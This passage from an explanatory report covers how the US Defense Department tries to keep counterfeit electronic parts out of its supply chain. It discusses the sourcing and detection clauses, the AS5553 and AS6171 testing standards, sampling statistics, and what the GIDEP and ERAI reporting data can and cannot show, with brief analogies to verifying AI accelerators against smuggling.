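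The contracting officer learns from the written notice about a third-category supplier that a purchase is risky, before anyone has found anything wrong with the parts. The notice doesn't go into GIDEP, so other buyers learn about a broker only after one of its customers has reported a suspect part.

### A management standard, and an overhaul

The two clauses tell contractors to follow industry standards but do not name any. The main standard for buying and managing parts is AS5553, which the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2009. It applies to organisations that buy electronic parts and build them into equipment, including repair depots and companies that assemble boards for others. A separate standard, AS6171, covers laboratory tests.

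The current edition of SAE International's AS5553 standard is AS5553E, *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts; Avoidance, Detection, Mitigation, and Disposition* (2025). It is meant to supplement a company's existing quality system, such as one based on ISO 9001, with counterfeit controls. How much a company must do depends on how critical the equipment is and how reliable it needs to be. The standard leaves the legal question of fraud to lawyers.

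SAE published the revision in November 2025. Its public summary describes the scope but doesn't list changes from the previous edition, so the new revision letter alone isn't evidence that SAE has changed its approach. The revision didn't require a change to the Pentagon's clauses, because the detection clause allows contractors to use "current" recognised standards and the sources clause cites the Pentagon's list of adopted standards only as an example.

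The counterfeit rules largely survived the government's overhaul of its procurement rules in 2025 and 2026, which aims to remove anything that isn't required by law or essential to sound purchasing. They probably survived because section 818 requires them. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, which took effect on 1 February 2026, keeps the order of sources and all twelve areas of the detection system. It still requires officials to put both clauses in contracts, and the clauses keep their January 2023 dates.

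The overhaul did change some details. For example, it renumbered the clause on purchasing systems, but the detection clause still refers to the old number. The Pentagon also reissued the part of its regulations that contains the cost rule (Department of War, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, 2025). All of this is provisional. The new texts are instructions to contracting officers, and *DoD Issues FAR and DFARS Revolutionary Overhaul Class Deviations*, by the consultancy Redstone GCI, reported that the government planned to follow them with formal proposals for public comment.

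### Buying 200 old memory chips

Suppose a repair contractor subject to both clauses needs 200 memory chips for cockpit displays, and the original manufacturer stopped making them years ago. The contractor must start with a good-faith search of the first category. If an aftermarket company still makes the chip with the manufacturer's permission, the contractor must buy from that company, even if a broker could deliver sooner.

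No such company exists, and no approved source has any stock. The contractor then turns to an independent distributor it has vetted under industry standards. This distributor has 120 chips and can document every owner back to the manufacturer. The contractor may buy them without notifying the Pentagon, but it is responsible for their authenticity and must keep the documents. If one invoice in the chain were missing, the contractor would also have to inspect, test and authenticate the chips.

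The other 80 chips are available only from a broker that the contractor hasn't approved. The contractor can still buy them, but it has to notify the contracting officer and arrange for testing. It doesn't have to wait for a reply. A laboratory then finds signs of sanding on several of the 80. The contractor quarantines the batch, reports it to the contracting officer and GIDEP, and starts looking for replacements. Because it followed the source rules and found the problem itself, it has a good case for charging the Pentagon for the wasted chips.

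Now suppose the distributor mentions that it puts customer returns back on the same shelf as the 120 chips. The contractor can no longer confirm that all 120 are unused, so it must notify the Pentagon and have these chips tested as well, even though their documents are complete and the distributor has done nothing dishonest.

### What a complete trail proves

The distributor's stock exposes a weakness in the main premise of the rules. Its records could accurately show that it bought 120 authentic chips, sold some of them, and took back as many as it sold. But a customer could have kept the authentic chips and returned salvaged ones with the same markings. The records track a quantity of chips by part number and date code, so unless each chip has its own identifier, they can't show that the returned chips are the ones the distributor sold. The clause requires a test when the contractor can't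 rule out mixing, but the contractor usually has to take the supplier's word about returns.

Forged documents are a more direct problem. A broker can copy an authentic certificate and send it out with any number of salvaged chips. If a buyer calls the manufacturer, it may confirm that it made that lot and sold it to the distributor named on the certificate, but this doesn't show that the chips in the box came from that lot.

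One respondent made much the same point to the Department of Defense, adding that a paper trail doesn't show whether the parts were stored or handled properly. The department conceded that traceability "does not guarantee the authenticity of all parts", but considered the cost justified by the harm that counterfeits can do.

Despite this concession, the records can still be useful if they are harder for a counterfeiter to produce than for an honest seller. Imagine 1,000 batches on the open market, of which 100 are counterfeit. If 60% of the honest sellers have complete papers and 30% of the counterfeiters can forge them, a buyer who insists on complete papers will find 540 authentic batches and 30 counterfeit ones. The risk falls from 10% to about 5%. If forgery becomes easier and 60% of the counterfeiters manage it, the risk returns to 10% and the papers no longer help the buyer avoid counterfeits.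 These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that works at first can weaken as sellers learn what buyers ask for.

The sources clause makes this worse because a break in the trail triggers its testing requirement. A dishonest broker with perfect forgeries may therefore avoid the testing that an honest broker faces after admitting that an invoice is missing. The detection clause offers some protection, since it requires contractors to choose tests based on the risk of receiving a counterfeit. A contractor that takes this seriously will also test some parts with complete papers, especially old parts that are hard to find.

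For accelerators, the trail would also have to continue after delivery, through every later sale and move. The Pentagon's tracking requirement ends when the government accepts the product, because by then the part has reached the customer that the rules protect. A smuggled H100 may have an accurate history from TSMC to Nvidia to a server maker to a distributor in Malaysia, because the diversion happens after that.

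Because the Pentagon is the customer, it can also enforce its record-keeping rules by refusing to pay suppliers. A government that wants to track AI chips abroad usually isn't the buyer. It can threaten to withhold export licences from sellers, but later entries in the record would have to come from whoever holds the chips, and a smuggler already has the chips and has a strong incentive to fabricate the next entry.

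## Inspecting and testing a suspect part

The 80 memory chips from the unapproved broker would go to a test laboratory, which would probably follow AS6171. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) applies only to parts that a buyer can't trace to their maker, that come from a broker, or that give some other reason for concern. SAE warns in the standard, "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." In SAE's view only an unbroken chain of custody could do that, and forged documents make even the chain uncertain. A laboratory can find good reasons to reject a chip. If it finds none, the chip is less likely to be fake, by an amount that depends on which tests the laboratory ran and how many chips it tested.

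### From a risk score to a test plan

The detection clause tells contractors to choose tests that suit the risk, and AS6171 does this with a risk score. Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, an overview by the chair of the committee that maintains the standard, lists what goes into it:

- the supplier, and how likely it is to deliver a counterfeit;
- the component, and the worst effect on the product if it fails;
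- the product, and the worst effect if the whole product fails;
- adjustments for how hard the part is to find and whether anyone has reported problems with it.

*A Semi-Quantitative Risk Assessment Standard for Counterfeit Electronics Detection* (Collier, Walters and colleagues, 2014) describes how the score places the part in one of five tiers, from very low to critical, each with its own level of testing. The method is only semi-quantitative, because many of its numbers start as someone's judgement. Azarian says the standard still needs better ways of quantifying risk, among other things.

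An unapproved broker and a discontinued part would both raise the score of the cockpit chips. But a laboratory often can't work out the score on its own, because its customer may not know where the chips are going. PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for the assessors who accredit laboratories, requires a laboratory that hasn't received a risk tier from the user to run at least the moderate sequence.

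For a complex chip, the moderate sequence has ten tests. Five are visual inspections, and two use X-rays to identify materials. The other three are X-ray imaging, an examination of the opened package, and a basic electrical test at room temperature.

The laboratory begins with tests that are cheap, easy and effective. If it finds a suspect chip, it tells the customer, who can reject the lot or pay for more evidence. Suppose visual inspection costs $500, the remaining tests cost $5,000, and four lots in ten fail visual inspection. Running it first and stopping when a lot fails cuts the average cost from $5,500 to $3,500. These figures are invented, but this approach saves money whenever a cheap test rejects many lots. It also preserves evidence, since a technician can't look for scratches on a package after dissolving it.

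### What each test can reveal

Inspectors first look over every chip in the lot, then examine a sample under a microscope. They look for misspelt or crooked markings, date codes that don't match the paperwork, and bent or previously soldered pins. They may also find ghost markings, the faint remains of an earlier label under the new one. Weighing and measuring a chip can reveal that it is in the wrong package.

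Other visual tests check for remarking and resurfacing, the main methods of the Shantou workshops. Technicians apply solvents that should not affect the original surface but may dissolve a coating added later to hide sanding marks. ERAI's *SAE Releases "A" Revision to AS6171 Slash Sheet 2* lists two such solvents, one for epoxy and urethane and another for polymers. An electron microscope can also show whether the surface has the texture of moulded plastic or of sandpaper.

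X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals in a chip's pins. Under X-rays, each element gives off energy at characteristic levels, which distinguishes pure tin from tin mixed with lead. If the maker used pure tin and the pins contain lead, someone may have recoated them with solder. X-ray imaging shows the die, the wires and the metal frame that holds them inside the package. It can reveal an empty package, a broken wire, or two types of die in a lot that should contain only one.

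Acoustic microscopy images a chip with ultrasound, which reflects strongly from any gap. Heating a chip to remove it from a board can separate the plastic from the die inside, leaving a gap that shows up in the image. The method is one of the few ways to see hidden damage from salvage without opening the chip.

Opening the package, usually with acid or by lifting off a lid, lets the laboratory read the maker's name and part number on the die. The wrong die, or no die at all, can be enough to show that the part is counterfeit, according to PJLabs. A salvaged chip will pass this test if nobody has changed its grade or maker's name.

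Electrical tests range from comparing the current and voltage at each pin to running the chip through its full set of functions. SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016) also covers temperature cycling, leak tests for sealed packages, and burn-in, which runs chips under stress to bring out early failures. A commercial chip with a military label may work perfectly at room temperature and fail only in the cold, so the moderate sequence could detect it only by inspecting its markings or its die.

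Material analysis can show what a coating or package is made of. Raman and infrared spectroscopy identify compounds by how they scatter or absorb light. Thermogravimetric analysis heats a small piece and records its changing weight as different ingredients burn off.

In design recovery, a much more ambitious test, the laboratory strips the die layer by layer, photographs each layer and works out how the circuit is connected. Comparing the result with the original design can expose an added circuit or a clone that looks genuine from outside. The AS6171 committee planned to combine this with "netlist assurance", a search of the recovered wiring plan for unwanted behaviour. In 2022 that method was still in development, and the published standard did not yet address tampered parts.

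| Test | What the laboratory compares the chip with | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Data sheet, and ideally a golden sample | None |
| Remarking and resurfacing | Expected behaviour of an original surface | May spoil the surface |
| X-ray fluorescence | The maker's list of materials | None |
| X-ray imaging | Golden sample, or other chips in the lot | Usually none |
| Acoustic microscopy | Golden sample, or other chips in the lot | Usually none |
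| Opening the package | Golden sample, or the maker's pictures of the die | Destroys it |
| Electrical test | Data sheet limits, or a golden sample | Usually none, though burn-in uses up some life |
| Raman and infrared spectroscopy | Reference spectrum, or a golden sample | Little or none |
| Thermogravimetric analysis | Reference material, or a golden sample | Destroys it |
| Design recovery | Design files, or a golden sample | Destroys it |

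A golden sample, a part known to be authentic, can be hard to find for a chip that went out of production years ago. If the laboratory has neither a golden sample nor a usable specification, AS6171 lets it check whether the chips in the lot are consistent with each other. This works well when a broker has mixed fakes with real chips, but badly when every chip is the same fake.

Under AS6171, the laboratory has to decide, with reasonable confidence, whether the evidence shows that a chip is more likely than not counterfeit. The standard doesn't set a number of defects that makes a chip counterfeit, and the laboratory must separate signs of counterfeiting from ordinary quality problems. If the chips pass, the laboratory can state on the certificate only that it found no evidence of counterfeiting in these tests.

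### How many chips to test

The general inspection covers the whole lot, but the laboratory does most of the other tests on a sample. AS6171 takes its sampling plan from a military specification for microcircuits and allows no failures. It has separate tables for lots of up to 200 chips and for larger lots. If one chip is suspect, testing stops, and the customer can choose to resume it with a larger sample or with every chip.

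How much a clean sample proves is a matter of counting. Suppose a lot has N chips, D of them fake, and the laboratory picks n at random. The chance that it misses every fake is

C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples that contain only good chips, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. If 8 of the broker's 80 chips are fake and the laboratory tests 22, it will miss them all about 7% of the time.

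For a very large lot, the formula is close to (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the share of fakes. With 22 chips and 10% fakes, that is 0.9²², or about 0.1.

| Lot size | Fakes | Chips tested | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 80 | 8 | 22 | 93% |
| Very large | 10% | 22 | 90% |
| Very large | 1% | 22 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 260 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 2,590 | 95% |

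A sample size that reliably exposes a badly contaminated lot can be nearly useless for finding a few fakes. This limits destructive tests most. A contractor might let the laboratory dissolve three of its 80 chips, which would be enough if the whole lot were fake, but no buyer would destroy 260 chips to find ten bad ones. *Silicon Dating* makes the same criticism of destructive testing.

The last two rows show a separate problem. If the concern is a fixed number of fakes, such as ten, a lot ten times as large needs about ten times as many checks, whereas the sample hardly needs to grow with the lot if the concern is a percentage.

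All these figures assume a random sample. In the P-8A case, Tandex screened the first 50 of about 300 chips. If three of the chips were fake, a random sample of 50 would have had a 42% chance of including at least one of them. But the first 50 might all have come from the same reel or tray, in which case testing them would have revealed little about the rest.

### What 65% coverage means

The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every fake it tests. To estimate how far that is true, the standard lists 69 counterfeit defects, such as ghost markings, broken wires and the wrong materials, and gives each combination of test and defect a level of confidence. The average across the defects relevant to the part is the plan's counterfeit defect coverage (CDC). The target for the moderate tier is 65%.

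A test plan's average confidence can hide a defect that the plan never detects. If a plan detects five relevant defects with confidence of 95%, 95%, 85%, 50% and 0%, the average is 65%, but a counterfeit whose only fault is the fifth defect will always pass. The laboratory therefore has to list "not-covered defects", which the plan can't detect, and "under-covered defects", for which confidence is below the target. In this example, the fifth defect is not covered and the fourth is under-covered. The customer should read those lists before the average.

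SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* also describes how to choose the tests that give the highest CDC within a set time and budget. At any tier except critical, a buyer can adjust those limits until the coverage is high enough. SAE International offers a free web tool that helps with this.

CDC is an average over kinds of defect, so a CDC of 65% isn't the chance of catching a given fake. A badly made fake with six defects is much easier to catch than a carefully made one with a single defect. As a rough illustration, suppose that the tests expose each fake in the sample 65% of the time. Testing a sample of 22 parts from a large lot would then detect 10% contamination about 77% of the time instead of 90%, and 1% contamination only about 13% of the time. If all the fakes share a defect that the plan doesn't cover, testing more parts won't help.

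It's also unclear how accurate the confidence levels are. Azarian lists "unbiased data" on how well the tests work against counterfeits of different types and workmanship among future needs. Without such data, CDC is better for comparing two test plans than for predicting how many fakes will get through.

### Telling a used chip from a new one

Careful salvage leaves few of those 69 defects, so researchers have looked for signs of wear in the circuit itself. Ordinary electrical measurements don't detect this wear well, because new chips vary so much that a worn one often falls within the normal range. *Silicon Dating* reports that the best non-destructive method of this kind correctly classified only 19.2% of recycled microcontrollers.

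The paper's own method uses SRAM, a type of memory built into most processors. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in two matching halves, and tiny differences between the halves determine whether the cell starts as a one or a zero when the power comes on. A new chip starts with roughly equal numbers of each. Use wears the halves unevenly, so a cell that has spent years holding a zero becomes more likely to start as a one. In five typical programs for small devices, the average bit held a one only 22.7% of the time, so a used chip should start with more ones than zeros.

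The researchers measured 18 new Texas Instruments microcontrollers. They then ran a different program on each of five chips for 156 hours, at high voltage and 80°C, to imitate five years of use. They used these measurements to simulate 1,000 new chips and 1,000 used ones. The method correctly identified 84.1% of them as new or used without information about which program a chip had run, and 92.0% with it. For chips with about five months of use, the figures were 72.9% and 82.8%. Accuracy was lower, between 64% and 70%, for chips that had stored English text, which has a more even mix of ones and zeros.

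That isn't accurate enough for a rule that allows no failures. At the 84.1% setting, the paper's figures imply that the method wrongly flags about 17% of new chips. A sample of 22 new chips would then produce at least one false alarm 98% of the time. Even at the 92.0% setting, 84% of such samples would fail. A laboratory could demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but it would then miss more used chips. Averaging the scores of all 22 chips might work better, at least if the whole lot had the same history.

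SRAM's starting pattern can also help identify a chip's manufacturer. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* used seven statistics from that pattern to sort 345 chips from five manufacturers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of matching chips found, was 93% for the manufacturer and 71% for the part number. A laboratory would need a set of chips known to be authentic to train the system. The 93% score is also for telling five known manufacturers apart, which is easier than recognising a clone from a factory the system has never seen.

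Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*, test a chip's timing instead. Wear slows some signal paths through a chip more than others. Their method uses the design files to predict which paths will slow most and which least, then measures each path's delay by raising the chip's clock speed until the path fails. After correcting for differences in manufacturing, it compares the two groups. If their delays have drifted apart by at least 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), it classifies the chip as used. The method needs no golden sample because both groups are on the same chip.

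The team simulated five circuits when new and after each month of use up to a year, and the method classified all 65 cases correctly. The drift was less than 1 picosecond in new circuits and between 12 and 36 picoseconds after one month. The result is promising, but the team tested no physical chips, and the simulated circuits aged at 125°C. The tester also needs the design files, which a broker's customer is unlikely to have.

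A chipmaker can make used chips much easier to detect by building in an ageing sensor. One design uses two ring oscillators, loops of logic gates that switch back and forth at a steady rate. The first runs all the time and the second rarely, so a growing difference in speed shows that the chip has been in use. Manufacturing differences between the two can blur the result, so a later version stores an oscillator's original speed in permanent memory and compares its current speed with that. *Silicon Dating*, published in 2020, cites accuracy above 99% within a month of moderate use, but reports no known system that included such a sensor. Building sensors into future chips also doesn't help with testing obsolete ones.

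### Testing an accelerator

Unlike old memory chips, accelerators are still being produced by their maker, so Nvidia can supply golden samples, design files and test programs if it chooses to cooperate. SAE International's *AS6171/2 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) covers multi-chip modules, so it seems to apply to an H100 package, which has several dies side by side. However, it says that components outside its focus may need further checks. In 2022 the SAE committee was still working on methods for assemblies such as boards and servers.

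The most useful tests would be simple ones, such as weighing a server, opening it, comparing its parts with a golden sample, and running a calculation that only a real H100 could finish within a set time. Each of these, except perhaps weighing, should expose a dummy server with genuine stickers. The timed calculation would also expose a slower chip labeled as an H100, as long as the inspector knows the answer came from the machine in the room. X-ray fluorescence and close visual inspection could show whether someone has removed and resoldered a package.

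X-ray imaging and acoustic microscopy are harder to use. In a flat X-ray image, the stacked memory dies, the wiring slab beneath them and the solder connections all overlap. A three-dimensional scan can separate them, but it takes longer and generally shows less detail in a large package. The ultrasound used in acoustic microscopy has to pass through any metal lid and many internal layers, each of which reflects some of it. Both methods would be most useful in a laboratory, for comparing a suspect unit that has been removed from its server with a golden sample.

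Opening packages and recovering designs makes sense only for a few units, for example if a government suspects a factory has changed the design. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so recovering its full circuit would be a huge project. A finding would also apply only to the chip the laboratory destroyed, unless there were good evidence that the others were identical.

Wear tests, which a repair depot would use to reject used chips, might also help AI inspectors check claims that chips have sat unused. An inspector usually doesn't care whether an accelerator is second-hand, but if a company claims that 500 accelerators have been in storage since delivery, signs of heavy use would contradict the claim. Nobody has shown that the published methods work for this. The SRAM method was tested on small microcontrollers, and using it on an accelerator would require the maker to let inspectors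 read the memory before the startup software overwrites it.

None of these tests can tell an overproduced die from an authorised one, and the SRAM paper acknowledges this limit in its own method. Physical inspection also won't reveal changed firmware. By 2022, the AS6171 committee had included unexpected firmware behaviour in a proposed list of tampering defects, but both the list and a method for checking a chip's digital contents were still only proposals. To tell one H200 from another, a laboratory needs a trustworthy identifier.

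The sampling formula, by contrast, applies to AI chips unchanged. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten dummy units among 1,000 has to check about 260, assuming each check is reliable. But the inspector needs a complete list of the accelerators at the site to choose those 260 at random, because a unit that isn't on the list can't be selected, however large the sample.

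## What the detection record shows

The random sampling that AS6171 prescribes for a single lot could also work for a whole supply chain. Someone could pick a few thousand parts at random from everything the Pentagon buys, test them, and estimate what share are fake. The main studies of counterfeit parts instead relied on fakes that somebody had already noticed, or on parts bought from sellers likely to supply fakes. The results leave little doubt that counterfeits reach weapons, but they don't show how common fakes are or whether the Pentagon's rules have reduced them.

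### Fakes, finds and reports

The number of reports in a database depends on prevalence (the share of parts that are fake), detection (the share of those fakes that somebody notices) and reporting (the share of noticed fakes that somebody submits). Leaving false alarms aside:

reports = parts bought × prevalence × detection rate × reporting rate

A database shows only the result of this multiplication. Suppose buyers report 200 fakes one year and 100 the next. These invented figures give three possible explanations:

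| | Fakes bought | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 200 |
| Second year, if there are fewer fakes | 500 | 50% | 40% | 100 |
| Second year, if the fakes are better | 1,000 | 25% | 40% | 100 |
| Second year, if people report less | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |

The number of suspect parts reported to ERAI, a company that runs a database of them, fell in 2017. Akhoundov's *2017 ERAI Reported Parts Analysis* suggests three kinds of possible cause: more careful purchasing and more customs seizures, weak enforcement of reporting requirements, and fakes good enough to escape detection. The count alone isn't enough to tell which of these explains the fall.

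### The Commerce Department's survey

Rising counts are just as ambiguous. In June 2007, the Naval Air Systems Command suspected that a growing number of counterfeit and defective parts were getting into weapons, and asked the Commerce Department to investigate. The resulting study, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), covers 2005 to 2008. According to Botwin's *Counterfeits and the U.S. Industrial Base* (2010), the bureau surveyed 83 manufacturers of chips and other components, 98 distributors and brokers, 32 circuit-board companies, 121 contractors and subcontractors, and 53 Pentagon organisations.

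Of these 387 respondents, 39% had encountered counterfeits. The number of incidents they reported rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. But the Bureau of Industry and Security counted each encounter with a suspected or confirmed counterfeit as one incident, whether it involved one part or a thousand. The 2008 figure could therefore represent about 9,000 fake parts or several million. It could also include the same batch more than once if a distributor and its customer both reported it.

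The Bureau of Industry and Security designed its questionnaire to quantify "reported identification of counterfeits", so the survey left out fakes that nobody had noticed, and there may have been many. The bureau found that companies assumed others in the supply chain were testing parts, and that they kept few records of counterfeits. A company that reported no incidents may have bought no fakes, or it may never have checked for them. Some of the increase may also have come from companies checking more carefully.

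### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012) examined parts that contractors, test laboratories and the Pentagon's supply agency had identified as suspect in 2009 and 2010. The roughly 1,800 cases involved more than a million parts, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), or an average of about 560 per case. The Commerce survey found far more cases in 2008 alone, but it included chipmakers and distributors that also had commercial customers.

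The totals are approximate even for cases the committee examined closely. The hearing figure for L-3 displays with suspect memory chips was more than 500, but the final report says more than 400, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The investigators could see much more than a public database would have shown. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) noted that the companies involved hadn't reported the vast majority of these cases to the Pentagon or criminal authorities. But the committee could still see only the fakes that somebody had already found.

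The Senate Armed Services Committee traced about 100 cases back through their sellers and found that 70% of the suspect parts came from China. In ERAI's 2017 reports, by contrast, more than half of the known suppliers were American. Both findings can be true, because a company that reports a part usually knows who sold it the part but may not know where that seller got it. For example, the SH-60B's transistors came to Raytheon from an American distributor but had passed through Shenzhen several sales earlier. Akhoundov also warned that companies may be less willing to name a supplier in China.

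### Sixteen orders from an invented company

Congress's auditors at GAO bought parts themselves for *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). They created a fictitious company, with fictitious employees and a website, and applied to join three online marketplaces for military-grade parts. Two accepted the company, and none of the three contacted its references.

The auditors received offers from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. They ordered 16 parts from 13 vendors, all Chinese:

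- seven were obsolete or rare parts;
- five were real parts, but with date codes later than the last date of production; and
- four had part numbers that had never existed.

The vendors filled every order. An independent laboratory tested the first 12 parts and classed all of them as suspect counterfeit.

Only seven of GAO's 16 orders, those for obsolete or rare parts, could have been filled with a genuine part, so the 100% failure rate is weaker evidence about the market than it sounds. The other nine asked for chips dated after production had ended or for parts that don't exist, which tested whether sellers would lie. GAO also chose from the cheapest offers, which may well have made fakes more likely. It warned that its results couldn't be used to estimate how widespread counterfeiting was, though they do show how easily a buyer who chooses on price can end up with fakes.

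Each of the 12 parts failed at least three laboratory tests, but none failed every test. One memory chip contained a die that matched the authentic part, so a laboratory that only opened the package might have accepted it. But solvent removed the chip's markings, and its date code was 2007, four years after the manufacturer last shipped that part.

### Gaps in the Pentagon's database

GAO returned to the subject in 2016 with a review of all 526 suspect-counterfeit reports in GIDEP, the database shared by government and industry, from October 2010 to September 2015. The annual number of reports fell by 84%, even though the Pentagon began requiring them from its own agencies in 2013 and from many contractors in 2014.

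| Who submitted the report | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent distributors | 152 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Test laboratories | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment manufacturers | 27 | 76 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| Other companies | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Government agencies | 2 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **261** | **126** | **52** | **44** | **43** |

Most of the fall in reports has little to do with the number of counterfeits in circulation. Early in fiscal year 2011, GIDEP let people submit reports without naming the supplier. Pentagon officials said this amnesty temporarily increased reporting, mostly by distributors that have submitted few reports since. Excluding reports from distributors and test laboratories, the total was 37 in 2011, 111 in 2012 and 29 in 2015. Officials linked the high numbers in 2011 and 2012 to attention from Congress, which had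 prompted contractors to check their stock.

A few companies' reporting can also change the total a lot. Three distributors and two equipment manufacturers submitted 225 of the 526 reports. One manufacturer named the same distributor in 30 reports within seven months.

GAO found clear signs of under-reporting by the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts. DLA submitted nine GIDEP reports in five years. In a separate quality database, GAO found 268 records that Pentagon staff had marked as suspect counterfeit, but could clearly match only ten of them to GIDEP reports. DLA was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of the 268, and had submitted only one of the ten matching reports. Some of the other suspicions quickly proved wrong, but officials acknowledged that at least some of the parts should have been reported to GIDEP.

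DLA usually reported a suspect part only as "nonconforming", meaning that it doesn't meet its specification, and restricted the report to government readers. It then waited for a criminal investigation, which could take five to seven years, before calling the part counterfeit. By then a warning would have been little use to other buyers. Some contractors were reluctant to report parts because they feared that a supplier would sue them if a part turned out to be genuine, even though the law offers some protection to companies that make a reasonable effort to check.

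### When most alarms are wrong

The agencies and contractors that GAO interviewed disagreed about how much evidence is needed to report a suspected counterfeit. One contractor reported a part at the first sign that it might be counterfeit, while DLA wanted near certainty. The better policy depends partly on how rare counterfeits are.

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 parts, of which 50 are fake, and a test that catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 2% of good parts. On average, the test will flag 47.5 fakes and 199 of the 9,950 good parts, so only about 19% of the roughly 247 flagged parts will be fake. If the parts came from a worse source and 1,000 of them were fake, the same test would flag 1,130 parts, and 84% of those would be fake. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence that a chip is fake if the chip came from an unknown broker than if it came from an authorised supplier.

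A second test can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, retesting the 247 flagged parts would leave about 45 fakes and four good parts, so 92% of the parts still flagged would be fake. Similarly, the navy's test centre in Crane, Indiana, combines the results of several tests into a score and reports a part once the score passes a threshold, which usually takes between a week and a month. This seems a better model than DLA's, because other buyers are warned in time to act.

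False alarms also make unconfirmed counts a poor guide to trends. If the number of fakes in the 10,000 parts fell from 50 to five, the number of alarms would fall only from about 247 to 205. In theory, an analyst can correct for this:

prevalence = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 247 alarms and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the correction gives about 50 fakes. If the rate were actually 2.4%, it would give only about seven. The correction therefore needs precise error rates, but Azarian says the field still lacks unbiased data for them. One contractor has sent samples of defective parts to its own laboratories and to independent ones to compare their accuracy, but GAO did not report their scores.

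An agency that tracks accelerators would have the same problem. If smugglers had taken 50 of 10,000 chips and 2% of the rest missed a location check because of network faults, about 199 legitimately held chips would look suspicious. Huizenga's amendment allows reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due, which would work like a second test.

### ERAI's yearly counts

ERAI covers commercial and defence suppliers, and GAO says most of its members are independent brokers. ERAI received more than 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeit parts from 2011 to 2015, over seven times as many as GIDEP. ERAI and government officials attributed the difference largely to ERAI's practice of not revealing who submitted a report.

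| Year | Parts reported | What affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 771, up to 20 December | No single cause identified |
| 2021 | About 570, calculated from the 2022 increase | Pandemic shutdowns |
| 2022 | 768 | Reopening of supply chains |
| 2023 | 786 | Little change |
| 2024 | 1,055 | One government batch of 248 fan assemblies |
| 2025 | 748 | No comparable batch |

These counts include parts that are faulty but not necessarily fake. The latest edition, Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, classed about 69% of the year's parts as suspect counterfeit and the other 31% as only nonconforming.

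Market conditions and working practices account for many of the changes. Akhoundov's *2019 ERAI Reported Parts Statistics* shows that capacitors made up 17% of reported parts during a capacitor shortage, compared with less than 3% in the decade to 2017. Reports fell in 2020 although chip sales rose, because factories had closed and fewer people were at work to report parts, according to SMT007 Magazine (2024). The fan assemblies accounted for most of the jump in 2024. Without them, the increase was 3%, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*.

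The 2025 total was 29% lower than the year before, or 7% lower excluding the fans. Global chip sales rose by about 26% over the same period. Akhoundov suggests this may be because AI components, which accounted for roughly 35% of the industry's growth, are harder to counterfeit given their complexity and regulatory controls. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether it is correct. They also don't measure diversion, since ERAI has no reason to list smuggled genuine chips.

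ERAI's records help show what buyers can miss. About 81% of the parts reported in 2025 had never appeared in the database before, so a buyer who only checked past warnings would have missed most of them. About 36% were still in production, so avoiding obsolete parts isn't enough either. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. If both percentages are shares of all suspect counterfeits, two-thirds of those with an electrical result had passed. The true share may be higher, because people often leave tests that parts passed out of their reports.

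All of these parts are in the database because someone detected a problem with them. The database therefore omits any fake that passed every test and any overproduced chip that nobody could tell from an authorised one.

In 2025, independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80% of the reports to ERAI, while component makers supplied 4% and equipment makers less than 1%. Akhoundov acknowledged in *2022 Annual Report* that some organisations fear reporting could expose them to liability or damage their brand. ERAI's figures therefore mostly reflect what distributors and laboratories find, and they leave out any suspect batch that a defence contractor scraps without reporting it.

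### Did the rules work?

None of these surveys, audits and counts measures the effect of the 2014 detection clause or the 2016 sources clause. The Commerce survey, the Senate inquiry and GAO's purchases came before both. GAO's review of GIDEP ended in September 2015, little more than a year after the first rule took effect. ERAI's counts cover the relevant years but don't separate contractors that had to follow the rules from everyone else.

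The best evidence in the rules' favour comes from agencies and contractors, who told GAO they were encountering fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. They were in a good position to know, but they also had an interest in reporting a decline. At least three of the seven contractors GAO interviewed had detection procedures before the 2014 rule required them, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rule.

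By autumn 2015, the Pentagon's contract management agency had found that about 80% of the suppliers it reviewed had processes for tracing parts, and about 70% had processes for reporting and quarantining fakes. The agency hadn't yet reviewed any individual contract for compliance with the 2014 requirement, and even full compliance wouldn't show how many fakes had got through.

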